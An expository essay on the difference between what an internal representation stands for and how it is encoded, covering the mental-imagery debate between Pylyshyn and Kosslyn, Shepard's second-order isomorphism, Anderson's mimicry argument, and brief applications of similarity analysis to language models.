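# Content and code in descriptions of internal states: mental images, brain maps and language models

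## What a representation says and how it is encoded

An internal representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, such as an object, a place or a fact. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) traces the idea back to Aristotle, who compared perception to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking on its iron or gold. Psychologists now use representations to explain how people remember and plan, neuroscientists look for them in nerve activity, and researchers who study language models ask what the numbers inside those models stand for. All of them borrow words for public representations, such as "image", "map" and "sentence". These words can describe what a state stands for or how it is built, and several long disputes have depended on which of the two a writer meant.

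The sentence "she has a large image of a mouse" can mean that she imagines a large mouse, perhaps one so close that it fills her view, or that the image in her head is itself large. Nobody confuses the two with photographs, because anyone can hold a small photograph of an elephant next to a poster of an ant, but nobody can take out a mental image and measure it. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, a book on vision and imagination, Pylyshyn finds the same ambiguity in every phrase of the form "an image of X with property P", where P can belong either to X, a thing in the world, or to the image, a thing in the head.

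A "small mental image" can mean an image that is itself small or an image of something small, and the choice of reading affects what an experiment can show. People take longer to report whether an imagined mouse has whiskers when they imagine the mouse as tiny. If images have a literal size, the delay could occur because the inner picture is small. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and critic of the picture theory (the view that mental images are encoded in a picture-like way), offers another explanation. People see few details when they look at small things, so when they imagine a small mouse, they leave out the whiskers and have to add them before they can answer. The same delay would occur if the image were encoded as a description, which has no literal size but can also leave out details.

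### Content, code, medium and vehicle

Pylyshyn separates three levels at which a theorist can describe a representation: its content, its form and its substance.

The content of a representation is the thing it represents and what it represents that thing as. The thing need not exist, since people can think about unicorns. Two representations of the same thing can differ in content. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but a person who thinks of a point of light as the evening star may not expect to find it at dawn, so the difference shows in behaviour. Content can also be wrong, as when someone takes a white wall to be red. Martínez lists the need to allow for such errors among the constraints on a theory of representation that most theorists accept.

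Pylyshyn uses "form" to mean the system of codes in which a mind or machine writes down a content, together with the rules for combining the parts. These rules let the system represent things it has never encountered, as grammar lets a speaker build new sentences. This level can be called "code" for short, though many authors, including Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, call it format. Their paper *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* gives the everyday example of a photograph as opposed to a description in words. According to Martínez, questions about format have usually been about which computations a given kind of internal state makes possible. He adds that few general theories of format exist, and philosophers still argue about how cleanly it can be separated from content.

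Substance is the physical stuff, such as brain tissue or computer memory, and "medium" is another name for it. Pylyshyn warns that writers on imagery often run code and medium together. They speak of the "size" of an image and leave open whether they mean some formal property of the code or an actual extent of brain tissue. (The word "feature" has a similar double use in work on language models, where it can name a property of the text or a part of the model.)

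A fourth term, which philosophers call the vehicle, refers to the particular state that does the representing. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, treats the distinction between vehicle and content as common knowledge and cites the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Ruth Millikan for it. On her account, the contents of mental states belong to the person and are what that person sees, believes or wants. The vehicles are events, processes or states inside the person that cause behaviour, and they sit below the level at which we describe someone as a person. The term also lets researchers be cautious because, as Martínez explains, they can call a pattern of nerve activity a vehicle without yet claiming what it represents, or even that it represents anything.

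A kitchen card that reads "The kettle is hot" illustrates the difference between content, code, medium and vehicle. The content is that the kettle is hot, the code is written English, the medium is ink on card, and the vehicle is this particular inscription. A second card with the same words is a new vehicle with the same content and code. Calling out the warning in French keeps the content but changes the code, medium and vehicle.

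### A square on a grid

A small example shows how far code and content can vary independently. A grid has eight columns and eight rows, each numbered from 0 to 7 starting at the top left. A filled square four cells wide has its top left cell in column 2 and row 3, so it covers columns 2 to 5 and rows 3 to 6.

A bitmap can record a filled square on an 8-by-8 grid with a 1 for each filled cell and a 0 for each empty one, which takes 64 bits. Another way is to record only the position of the square's corner and the length of its side. The column and row numbers each run from 0 to 7, so each takes three bits. The side can be 1 to 8 cells long, so it also fits in three bits if it is stored as the length minus one. Column 2 is then 010, row 3 is 011, and a side of 4 is 011, which gives the nine-bit record 010011011.

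Both records have the same content in the relevant sense, because each stands for the same filled square in the same position. But some tasks take more work with one record than with the other.

| Task | Bitmap, 64 bits | Corner and side, 9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given cell is filled | Read one bit | Compare the cell's column and row with the edges of the square |
| Find the area | Count the filled cells | Multiply the side by itself |
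| Move the square one cell to the right | Change eight bits | Add one to the column number |
| Cut off one corner cell | Change one bit | Impossible: no string stands for the result |
| One bit flips by accident | A hole in the square, or a speck outside it | The whole square moves or changes size |

The bottom row matters for research. Two systems that use these two codes can give identical correct answers to every question about the square, so correct answers don't show which code a system uses. Mistakes can help show this, because a system that loses single cells behaves as expected of a bitmap, while one that misplaces the whole square behaves as expected of the short code. The time each task takes can also be a clue, but only with an assumption about the steps the system goes through.

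The short code can be short because its reader, the person or procedure that uses the record, already knows that it describes a filled square. An 8-by-8 grid has room for only 204 different filled squares, counting all sizes and positions, while a bitmap can record any of about 18 billion billion patterns. The reader must also take the nine bits as a column, a row and a side. A reader that takes them as a single binary number gets 155, and one that forgets to add one to the last three digits to get the side draws a square of three cells by three. The bitmap depends on its reader too, though this is easier to overlook. A program that reads the same 64 bits as four rows of sixteen finds two separate oblongs, each four cells wide and two high.

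Many philosophers hold that this dependence is part of what representation is. Martínez discusses the rings in a tree stump. An onlooker can count them to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so for the tree they represent nothing. On the view he describes, a representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it. Likewise, a scientist's ability to read a pattern in a brain or a model does not show that anything inside the system uses it.

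Neither record has to be square. Computer memory is a series of numbered positions, and programs usually store a grid row by row, so the cell in column *c* and row *r* goes to position 8*r* + *c*. The filled square then takes up positions 26 to 29, 34 to 37, 42 to 45 and 50 to 53, four runs with gaps between them. A cell and the cell directly below it are eight positions apart. The nine-bit record is a row of nine digits and has no square part.

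Some psychologists have used arrays as models of mental images. Pylyshyn points out that cells (25, 43) and (25, 44) of such an array look like neighbours on paper but are separate storage slots in the machine. A program can fetch either one by name without passing through anything in between. To make the program move from cell to neighbouring cell, a programmer has to add a rule. The programmer could add the same rule to a list of sentences about places, so the array by itself does not explain what the rule explains.

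### The error in both directions

The mouse sentence makes it easy to give the code a property that belongs to the content. Pylyshyn ranks cases of this mistake by how tempting they are. Hardly anyone thinks that an image of a cat must be furry, or that an image of an orange must be orange. It is harder to accept that an image of a big thing need not be bigger than an image of a small one, and harder still that imagining a long event need not take long. The intuition about size fails for words, since "microscopic" is longer than "big". It also fails for the nine-bit code, in which a single cell and a square that fills the whole grid take the same space.

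Time is a harder case, because thinking does take time. Pylyshyn compares an episode of imagining to a printed letter "a". Each printed "a" has some size, but the letter itself has none, because an "a" of any size is still an "a". Likewise, each episode of imagining a melody has some duration, but the fact that it is an episode of imagining that melody does not by itself determine how long it lasts. He allows one exception, which is when "imagine the melody" means going through its parts in order and at roughly the right pace. The episode will then last about as long as the melody because the instruction requires it, whatever code is used.

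Careful observation can lead to the same mistake. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, describes a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. An observer notices that a pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except when two long-short pairs come first. Opening the box would not reveal wiring that produces this pattern, because the pulses are Morse code for English words. Two short pulses stand for I, one short pulse stands for E, and long-short-long-short stands for C, so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If English spelling were different, the same box would produce a different pattern without any change to its wiring. Pylyshyn argues that many regularities found in research on mental imagery likewise come from what people know about the scene they imagine, but experimenters attribute them to the machinery of imagination.

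Pylyshyn calls the underlying mistake the "intentional fallacy", a term he takes from philosophers. The mistake is to treat what a thought is about as an object inside the head. "Intentional" here refers to aboutness, the way a thought is directed at an object, and not to doing something on purpose. (Literary critics use the same phrase for an unrelated mistake about authors' intentions.) A person who "examines her image" of a mouse is considering a mouse, which may or may not exist, and it is the mouse that she finds to be grey and whiskered. If she concludes that she has been inspecting a grey and whiskered inner object, she has confused her mental state with what it is about. In *Mental Imagery*, an entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, Pylyshyn writes that to have an image is to have an experience of seeing a possible world, and that this experience does not reveal the mechanisms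 that produce it.

This argument removes one reason for believing in inner pictures, namely that imagining feels like looking at one, but it does not show that there are none, as Pylyshyn accepts. He defends, as a "null hypothesis", the view that thinking in images uses the same code as other thinking and differs only in its subject matter, which is how things look. He calls the hypothesis provisional and testable, and admits that in his "heart of hearts" he does not believe it, but he complains that nobody has yet said properly what the difference is. *Visual Imagery*, a philosophical paper on whether imagery is visual in its format or in its content, rejects Pylyshyn's attempts to say what is visual about the contents. It still looks to content for the explanation, and proposes a different account of what is sensory about it.

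The opposite error gives the content a property that belongs to the code or the vehicle. Hurley warns against both errors, but this one receives less attention. An old example is the puzzle of why the world does not look upside down when the lens of the eye forms an upside-down image on the retina. The puzzle assumes that what a person sees must have the same orientation as the vehicle. But a person can see the world upright from an upside-down image, just as a reader of the bitmap can see an unbroken square even though the memory holds it as four separate runs.

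Counting the items in a code also doesn't show how many items are in its content. The bitmap has a separate bit for each of the sixteen filled cells, but a system using it may treat the square as one solid figure rather than sixteen things. The nine-bit record has no separate item for any cell, yet it fixes the state of all 64. Pylyshyn credits Dennett with the general point that a system can represent a spatial pattern without representing every part of it as a distinct element in its own place.

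### How something can represent without resembling

If a state need not look like its object, what connects the two? Even a likeness would do little to explain the connection. *Renewing the respect for similarity*, a paper on similarity in perception and learning, points out that an inner copy of an object only postpones the problem of making sense of it. If there were a little square in the head, something in the head would still have to recognise it.

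In *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested that theorists look for a match between the relations among objects and the relations among the internal states that represent them, instead of a match between each object and its own state. The internal state for a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light. They called this a second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a match between two sets that preserves the relations within them. "Second-order resemblance" is a looser name for the same idea.

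Let *D*(A, B) be how much two objects A and B differ, and let *d*(a, b) be how much the corresponding internal states a and b differ. First-order resemblance would require a to share properties with A, while second-order resemblance requires only that *d* corresponds to *D*. In a strict version, *d* equals *D* or is proportional to it. In a weaker version, only the order has to agree, so that *d*(a, b) is greater than *d*(a, c) whenever *D*(A, B) is greater than *D*(A, C).

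Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on the shapes of fifteen US states. Participants ranked all 105 pairs of states by how similar their shapes were, once from memory, with only the states' names, and once with the outlines in view. The two rankings agreed closely. In both, similarity followed properties of the shapes that can be seen on a map, so people who saw only names were not relying on how the names sound or which states border each other.

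The study is good evidence about content. People who know these states have information about their shapes that is detailed enough to order many pairs in nearly the same way from memory as from sight. Strictly, the study compares two sets of human judgments, and Shepard later stated the principle in those terms. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes him as saying that the relations among imagined objects must to some degree mirror the relations among the same objects when a person perceives them directly. The judgments are linked to the shapes themselves because they followed map properties.

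The study leaves almost everything about the code open. Somebody who has stored outlines of Colorado and Wyoming will judge the two to be very similar, and so will somebody who has stored only the words "plain rectangle, wider than it is tall" for each. Pylyshyn concludes from this that a second-order match will hold for any model that gets people's behaviour right, whatever form of representation the model uses. Geoffrey Hinton makes a related observation about Shepard's experiments on imagined rotation. The intermediate states of the imagined turn correspond to intermediate positions of the object, but this does not show that the internal representation has the object's spatial layout, and Hinton notes that Shepard recognised this.

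Amiri and Marsolek (2002) still see a use for the idea in the debate on imagery. In *Depicting second-order isomorphism and “depictive” representations*, a short reply to Pylyshyn, they object that he considers only first-order likeness between mental representations and displays in the world. They suggest that a system in which similar displays produce similar representations may help to settle whether picture-like representations contribute to the visual character of imagery. It may, but we would also need evidence other than similarity, as a few numbers can show.

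### What similarity data leave open

Suppose a system has to represent lengths of zero, one and two metres. One code uses the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as its states. Another uses the pairs (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). In both codes, neighbouring states are 1 apart and the first and last are 2 apart. For example, the distance between the first two pairs is the square root of 0.6² + 0.8², which is 1. Someone who knows only these distances cannot tell whether the system uses one number or two for each length.

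A code made of words can produce the same data. A system could use the words "none", "one" and "two" as its states and look up the difference between any two of them in a stored list with the entries 1, 1 and 2. Its similarity judgments will match those of the other two systems exactly, even though the words themselves have no distances between them.

The distances do not determine the content either. They fit three lengths, three towns evenly spaced along a straight road, or three o'clock, four o'clock and five o'clock equally well. To say that the states represent lengths, one needs to know more, such as what in the world causes them and what the system uses them for.

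These limits apply to representational similarity analysis, a method that is now common. Researchers take a set of items, compute how similar each pair is in one system, do the same for a second system, and compare the two tables of similarities. The two systems might be a brain and a set of human judgments, or two language models. The method is attractive because it can compare systems whose internal states have nothing physical in common, which it does by discarding the states and keeping only the relations among them.

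*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies the method to language models, citing Shepard and Chipman. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model uses for a word or a piece of text, and one can think of it as a point or an arrow in a space of many dimensions. According to a popular hypothesis, models encode concepts as directions in this space. Two concepts from different domains would then correspond if they shared a direction, which the paper counts as a first-order match. The paper instead tests for a second-order match, in which the concepts in one domain are arranged relative to one another as the concepts in a distant domain are. It compares only the rank order of the similarities. This guards against differences of scale that may mean nothing, but it also means that more codes count as a match. For example, the numbers 0, 1 and 3 have the distances 1, 2 and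 3, while 0, 1 and 10 have the distances 1, 9 and 10, and the two sets are identical by rank.

It is still easy to infer a shared code from similarity. The recent paper *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared judgments of how similar photographs of natural scenes are to one another with separate judgments of how similar their captions are. The two sets of judgments closely matched. The caption judgments also predicted the brain responses of other people who looked at the scenes, even when the people judging the captions had never seen the pictures. The paper infers from these results that vision and language have a "shared representational format".

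The finding is substantial because it shows that much of the structure people see in scenes survives translation into a sentence. The data directly support the claim of a shared format if "format" means a common pattern of relations, but not if it means a common code. A photograph and a caption are clearly in different codes, yet they led to nearly the same table of similarities, so two different codes inside the head could do so too.

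When two codes give the same distances between states, researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. One way to get it is to interfere with the states. In the example of the three lengths, suppose a researcher sets one of the stored numbers to zero in every state. If each length is stored as a single number, this erases all differences among the lengths. If each length is stored as a pair, erasing the second number leaves 0, 0.6 and 1.2, so the lengths stay in the right order at a smaller scale.

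## Scanning and rotating mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists studied the code of mental images by timing people, since no one can directly alter that code. They reasoned that if imagining is like handling a picture, people should take longer to rotate an imagined object through a larger angle and to scan between places that are farther apart on an imagined map. Both effects appeared in experiments, and the results became some of the most cited in research on imagery.

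Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published the rotation experiment in 1971. They showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional figures and asked whether both drawings showed the same object in different orientations. In half of the pairs, one object was the mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the objects, as it would if people turned one object in imagination at a steady speed until it matched the other. People also say they do this, and Pylyshyn does not dispute their description.

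In 1973, Stephen Kosslyn, the psychologist who became the main defender of picture-like images, found that people take longer to "see" a part of an imagined object when it is further from the part they are focusing on. But the longer paths also crossed more parts, so someone who had stored the object as a chain of linked statements, without any picture, would have had more links to pass and shown the same delay. In 1978, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser removed this flaw in a set of scanning experiments, which Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) review in a paper on their theory of imagery.

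In the best known of these experiments, participants learned to draw a map of a fictional island with seven objects on it, such as a hut, a tree and a rock. The experimenters placed the objects so that the 21 distances between them all differed by at least half a centimetre. Participants then imagined the map and focused on an object that the experimenter named. Next they heard another word, which named an object on the map half of the time. If it did, they had to scan across the image to that object and press a button when they reached it. If it did not, they pressed a different button. The time they took to reach the second object increased with its distance from the first.

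A control group also imagined the map and focused on a named object, but only had to decide whether the next word named something on the map, with or without using the image. Distance had no effect on their response times. Kosslyn and colleagues conclude that the distance effect comes from the image rather than from a more abstract record behind it. However, both groups had learned the map and differed only in whether the experimenters had told them to scan it, so the instruction to scan may have produced the effect.

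Another experiment in the set answered the objection that people may store neighbouring things together and so reach them faster. Participants studied a simple drawing of a face and learned how large to imagine it only after the drawing was gone. They took longer to scan from the mouth to the eyes when the image was larger, although its size could not have affected how they had stored the face.

### How Kosslyn's model works

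Kosslyn and colleagues wrote a computer simulation to show how a mind might produce such results. They began by comparing mental images to pictures that a computer generates from stored data and displays on a cathode-ray tube, the screen of an old television set. They call a mental image "quasi-pictorial" because it depicts an object without being a physical picture. In a depiction, any part of the image represents the corresponding part of the object, so the rear of an image of a car represents the rear of the car. The phrase "my car" does not depict the car, because the word "my" does not represent any part of it.

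The simulation keeps two kinds of long-term file. One kind lists the points that make up an object's appearance, each as a distance and an angle from a centre. Adding 30 to every angle turns the shape by 30 degrees, and doubling every distance doubles its size, so the program can draw the same file at any orientation and scale. The other kind contains statements of fact, such as where a part is attached and how to recognise it. The program draws the image by filling in points in a "surface matrix", an array of cells. The matrix is limited in extent, is sharpest at the centre, has too few cells to show fine detail, and loses its contents unless the program refreshes them.

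To form an image of a chair with a cushion, the program goes through these steps:

1. A procedure called PICTURE converts the stored points for the chair's overall shape into filled cells.
2. The program searches its facts about chairs and finds that they have cushions, which lie flush on the seat.
3. A procedure called FIND looks for the seat in the matrix by testing for patterns of points, and returns its position.
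4. A procedure called PUT works out the size and place of the cushion, and PICTURE draws it.

Each part adds a step, so an image with more parts should take longer to form, and experiments confirmed this. If the chair is so small that FIND cannot locate the seat, the program leaves the cushion out. In the model, this is why people form small images faster but need longer to examine them.

FIND also answers questions about a finished image. If a part is too small to show, another procedure enlarges the image. If the part lies off to one side, the program shifts the points until the part reaches the sharp centre. The program scans and rotates by moving the points in small steps, so a longer path or a wider angle takes more steps and more time. Kosslyn and colleagues say they used small steps because these let the program check whether it has gone far enough and keep distortions small enough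 for a simple procedure to repair.

The model can also turn an image by erasing the matrix and redrawing the object from its stored points at the new angle. The paper calls this a "blink", and its duration should not depend on the angle. Kosslyn and colleagues suggest that people usually avoid blinks because redrawing takes more time or effort. Their early results partly supported this. People told to change an image's size by a blink were generally slower than people who changed it gradually, but for scanning the gradual method was faster only up to a certain distance. So the array predicts that a large turn takes longer than a small one only if we also assume that people move the points gradually.

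### What people know about looking

Pylyshyn accepts most of the timings but attributes them to content. He argues that people who are asked to imagine something use tacit knowledge, which they may be unable to put into words, to work out what they would see if it were really happening. They then reproduce as much of it as they can. The task determines how long the imagining lasts, as it does when someone imagines a melody at its proper pace. People know that it takes longer to look across a long stretch of a map than a short one, so they take longer when they imagine doing it.

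The pulses of the Morse code box follow a spelling rule that is not in its wiring. Pylyshyn contrasts such regularities with those that come from the "cognitive architecture", the features of a mind that do not change directly when a person learns a fact, draws a conclusion or adopts a new goal. Only regularities that come from the architecture could reveal a special code for images.

Pylyshyn proposes a test of what he calls cognitive penetrability. An experimenter changes what people believe or how they understand the task, and checks whether the results change in a way that makes sense given the new belief. For example, people who imagine overlapping yellow and blue filters "see" some colour in the overlap. Those who do not know how filters mix generally get it wrong (real filters let green light through). A short lesson should change the colour they imagine, so the colour depends on what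 they know and is not evidence of how images encode colour. The test is reliable only when the results change. Results that stay the same could still come from knowledge, because some beliefs persist after people are told they are false.

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning. They showed participants a real map with a light at each place. Participants could switch the lights on and off, and whenever one came on, the previous one went out. The participants then imagined the same map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next lit place. The distance between the places made no difference to how long they took.

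In another variant, participants memorised a map, focused on one place in their image, and then heard the name of a second place. They had to give the compass direction from the second place back to the first. This required them to consider the map from the second place, but the instructions did not draw attention to how they got there. Again, distance had no effect. Pylyshyn concludes that people can choose to scan an imagined map or hop from place to place, and that the original instructions led them to scan.

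These results count against the claim that people must scan across a mental image to move their attention from one place to another. Kosslyn's simulation can still account for them, because it can erase an image and redraw it with a different place at the centre. But if the simulation produces a distance effect when it shifts the points and none when it redraws them, the island experiment is evidence about which process people used, and much weaker evidence that they used an array.

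Pylyshyn thinks mental rotation, unlike scanning, is probably not penetrable, and he does not explain it by tacit knowledge. He argues that people do not rotate the figure as a rigid whole. Eye-movement recordings by Just and Carpenter (1976) showed people looking back and forth between the two drawings to compare distinctive features. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, people judged whether a small figure was part of a larger one at another orientation, and the apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and how hard the comparison was. He suggests that limits on working memory may force people to work through small changes of angle, in which case larger rotations would take longer with any code.

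An experiment on imagined paper folding illustrates how this could happen. Shepard and Feng (1972) asked people whether two arrows on a flat sheet would meet if someone folded it, and people took longer to answer when the sheet needed more folds. Pylyshyn compares this to finding the fourth letter after M. Most people have to recite N, O, P, Q, because they have learned only which letter comes next. They may likewise know only what a single fold does, and so have to apply that knowledge once for each fold.

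### The defenders' answers

Kosslyn and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of these criticisms in 1979. Some critics suspected that participants guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and delayed their answers accordingly. Richman, Mitchell and Reznick had described a scanning experiment to people and asked how long they would expect to take, and people gave longer times for longer distances. Kosslyn and colleagues told 29 people about a scanning experiment in which some pairs of objects were closely associated, such as a tree and grass. These people estimated 1.66 seconds for associated pairs and 2.93 seconds for the rest, although association has no such effect when people really scan. Another 26 people read that objects close together might be hard to see distinctly. They estimated 2.32 seconds for a short distance and 1.28 seconds for a long one, the reverse of what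 happens in real scanning. Because people follow hints when they fill in a questionnaire, their estimates do not show why participants in the real experiment take as long as they do.

Richman and his co-authors also ran a scanning experiment that is harder to dismiss. Their map had two roads of equal length, one with a sign reading "80 miles" and the other with a sign reading "20 miles". People took longer to scan the road with the higher number. The two roads would be equally long in an array, so the times followed the distance the map represented. Kosslyn and colleagues reply that many things can change response times, and that an effect of labels in one experiment does not show that ordinary scanning times have the same source. They are right, but the experiment does show that content can produce a distance effect when the supposed length in the image stays the same.

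Pylyshyn says that tacit knowledge is knowledge of what a scene would look like to somebody who was there, not of what experimenters want, how the brain works or how psychological experiments turn out. Two findings in the 1979 paper bear on this version. Spoehr and Williams asked people whether three landmarks on an imagined map lay on a straight line. Although they did not mention scanning, people took longer to answer when the distances were longer. This seems to conflict with the compass experiment, which also asked about relative positions. Perhaps people trace a line when they check whether it is straight but not when they judge a direction, in which case both results depend on how people choose to do the task.

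The other finding is that the time people took to scan an imagined scene varied with the full three-dimensional distance between objects. Eye movements take longer when two objects are further apart in the field of view, however far apart they are in depth, so people were not copying the timing of their own eye movements. This counts against the simplest tacit-knowledge account, but not against one in which people imagine travelling through the scene.

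The defenders also answered one rival explanation of the delay with small images. On this explanation, people store an animal as a list of properties, with the most closely associated ones at the top, and call up fewer of them when they imagine the animal small. Kosslyn tested this with pairs such as a cat's claws and its head. People associate claws more closely with cats, but the head is bigger. They confirmed the claws faster when they had no instructions to use imagery, but found the head faster when they looked for the parts in an image. This is good evidence against a list ordered by association, but not against Pylyshyn's suggestion that people leave out whatever would be hard to see, since claws are harder to see than a head.

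Kosslyn and colleagues predict that knowledge can penetrate the processes that build and transform images, because imagination would be of little use otherwise, but that it cannot change the spatial structure of the matrix. For example, people should be unable to make the matrix four-dimensional at will. Pylyshyn replies that a person may be unable to imagine a four-dimensional block because she does not know where its edges and shadows would fall. Someone who did know could perhaps draw the right patterns in an ordinary matrix, and Kosslyn and colleagues admit that experimenters would find it hard to distinguish this from a change in the matrix itself.

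Experiments offer some evidence of the matrix's limits. Kosslyn asked people to imagine walking towards an object until it seemed to overflow their image, and then to estimate how far away it was. Larger objects overflowed at greater distances, and for objects that people had just seen in pictures, the angle of view at that point was roughly constant. A matrix of fixed size would produce this result, but a rough memory of how much fits into a real field of view would too. Pylyshyn makes a similar reply to the finding that images, like sight, lose detail towards the edges.

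### Is the array a picture?

By the late 1970s, leading imagery theorists denied believing in pictures in the head. Allan Paivio, who held that people store visual and verbal information in separate codes, wrote in 1976 that "no imagery researcher accepts the metaphorical view as a working theory". Kosslyn and James Pomerantz wrote of the same idea, "No serious student of imagery holds this view." Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, quotes both remarks and objects that these theorists had offered no alternative. They compared images to templates and to displays on a screen. Anderson asks how such a display differs from a spatial array of information about light, and how that array differs from a picture. Kosslyn's most explicit model at the time represented an image as a set of points in a two-dimensional space, which Anderson also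 counts as a picture.

He did not mean this as a refutation, because he thought both sides had given up the picture theory too soon. To show this, he defended a deliberately crude version in which a chess position is stored as several small, overlapping pictures with verbal labels such as "knight attacks king". Pylyshyn had objected that people forget meaningful parts of a scene, whereas a damaged photograph loses arbitrary patches. Anderson replied that a set of labelled pictures can also lose one meaningful part at a time.

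Kosslyn later tried to keep the idea of an array without claiming that mental images are literally pictures. In a 1994 book, he defined a depictive representation as one that specifies the locations and values of points in a space, but added that this space "need not be physical". For example, an array in computer memory has a "functional space". Its cells do not have to lie in rows and columns, but they function as if they did because of how the program reads them.

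Pylyshyn agrees about the computer but denies that a functional space explains anything. On a real surface, a moving point has to cross whatever lies in between, and the time it needs is the distance divided by the speed. In a stored array, that order of travel is only a rule that the theorist has added, as it would be for a list of sentences. Pylyshyn concludes that a functional space consists of nothing more than such added rules. The rule is no longer arbitrary if the array simulates a real surface in the brain, but then the theory is the literal picture theory, which makes a claim about the medium as well as the code. (Brain imaging later gave researchers a way to look for such a surface.)

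Kosslyn and colleagues had argued, by contrast, that rotation is explained at the level at which the structure is spatial, even if simpler operations make up the array, as simple instructions make up a computer program. There may also be a middle way between a real surface and an arbitrary rule. In a commentary on their paper, Hinton suggests that each cell could be a small processor with access only to its neighbours, though he warns that this scheme has problems of its own. A signal from one cell to another would then have to pass through any cells between them in the array, wherever in the brain the cells were. A functional space can therefore explain a distance effect if the theory specifies what restricts access. An array in ordinary computer memory has no such restriction.

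Kosslyn's other argument for a depictive code is that an array cannot show a shape without also giving it a size and an orientation, whereas a description can mention the shape alone. Pylyshyn agrees that people who imagine a letter B must make it either a capital or a small letter, but he points out that this follows from the task, since anyone who sees a B sees one or the other. Codes that are not picture-like can also make details compulsory. The nine-bit record of a square, for example, always gives a size and a position.

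Some spatial effects may come from the space outside the head. Podgorny and Shepard (1978) had people imagine a letter F on a visible grid and judge whether a dot fell on the letter. Response times followed a pattern very similar to the one for a real F. Pylyshyn suggests that people simply attended to the rows and columns that the letter would fill. In support, he cites Farah (1989), who found that people detected faint spots of light better when they attended to a letter-shaped region than when they tried to project an image onto it. People who imagine a map against a wall could likewise link places on the map to marks on the wall and then scan the wall.

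### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson had a more general reason for thinking that behaviour could not settle the dispute. A theorist cannot make predictions from a code without also specifying the processes that use it. Experiments therefore test the code and its processes together, and a theorist can change the code but keep the same predictions by changing the processes.

His proof describes a theory by its code and three processes. Encoding, *E*, converts a stimulus into an internal state. Transformation, *T*, converts one internal state into another, and decoding, *D*, converts a state into a response. Now take a rival theory with a different code, and let *f* be a rule that translates every state in the original code into a state in the rival code. Two different states must never have the same translation, and there must be a way to compute the reverse translation, *f*⁻¹. The rival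 theory can then copy the original in three steps:

1. It encodes each stimulus as the translation of the state that the original theory would give it.
2. To transform a state, it translates the state back with *f*⁻¹, applies *T*, and translates the result with *f*.
3. To respond, it translates the state back with *f*⁻¹ and applies *D*.

Each state in one theory now has a counterpart in the other, and the responses are identical. *f* changes the code the system uses for a content but not the content itself.

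Suppose that the original system stores a filled square on an 8-by-8 grid as a bitmap and the rival uses the nine-bit code. To move the square one cell to the right, the rival could convert its record into a bitmap, shift the filled cells and convert the result back. It could get the same result more simply by adding one to the column number, which changes 010011011 to 011011011. Anderson likewise notes that his proof shows that a suitable process exists but does not rule out a much simpler one. The example also shows why the condition on *f* matters. If the original system can represent a square with a missing corner, the rival cannot mimic it, because the nine-bit code has no translation for that state.

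Matching response times also requires assuming that each step in the rival theory takes as long as its counterpart. Anderson assumes that the rival's basic operations can be as fast as necessary, because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He then applies the argument to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed.

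| Process | Array | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the tilted letter | Copy its pattern of filled and empty cells | List its lines, their lengths and their angles to the letter's axis, and the axis's tilt |
| Turn it upright | Rotate the pattern by a small angle, and repeat | Change the recorded orientation by the same small angle, and repeat |
| Respond | Compare the cells with a stored upright letter | Compare the lengths and angles with a stored description |

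If each step covers 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees needs twelve steps whether the image is a description or an array, so both theories predict the same rise in time with the angle. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that nothing about a description requires it to change gradually. Swapping "left" with "right" and "up" with "down" would turn a letter by 180 degrees, so that turn should be easier than one of 45 degrees, but people find it harder. Anderson replies that nothing about an array requires gradual change either, because a computer can calculate a turn of 180 degrees in one step as easily as a turn of one degree. Both theories have to add the small steps as an assumption about the process.

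He rejects the evidence of introspection for a related reason. When people say that their images look like pictures, their reports are data for a theory to explain, but the theory need not contain anything with the properties they report. He remarks that when somebody says her mind is swarming with ideas, nobody infers that her mind contains a mental representation of a swarm of bees.

Anderson considered three things that might decide between pictures and descriptions. One was physiological evidence, which could do so in principle. If somebody opened the brain and found a grid of activity that matched the picture of an object, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain had encoded such a grid. He thought such a discovery unlikely, and he did not accept differences between the hemispheres as a substitute, since the right hemisphere might store descriptions of visual things or be better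 at processing them.

The other two are parsimony and efficiency. A single code for words and scenes would need only one set of laws, so it would become implausible if many experiments found different laws for the two. But an efficient system often has special codes for different kinds of information, as some programming languages have lists, arrays and strings. Anderson notes that one code would be more parsimonious, but separate codes for visual, verbal and abstract information would be more efficient. He expected that even if research settled how many codes there are, it would not show whether any was picture-like.

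Kosslyn and colleagues call the formal proof "totally uninteresting", because anyone can make a clumsier copy of a theory by adding an operation and its reverse. This objection only partly applies to the letter example, since changing one recorded angle is no clumsier than moving every point in an array. They therefore also object to the example itself, because a description can record a letter's shape separately from its tilt, and a system that uses one could compare shapes directly without rotating anything. An array combines shape and orientation, so a system that matches letters to upright templates has to rotate them first. The array theory therefore provides an independent reason to expect rotation, while the description theory does not unless it also ties shape to orientation.

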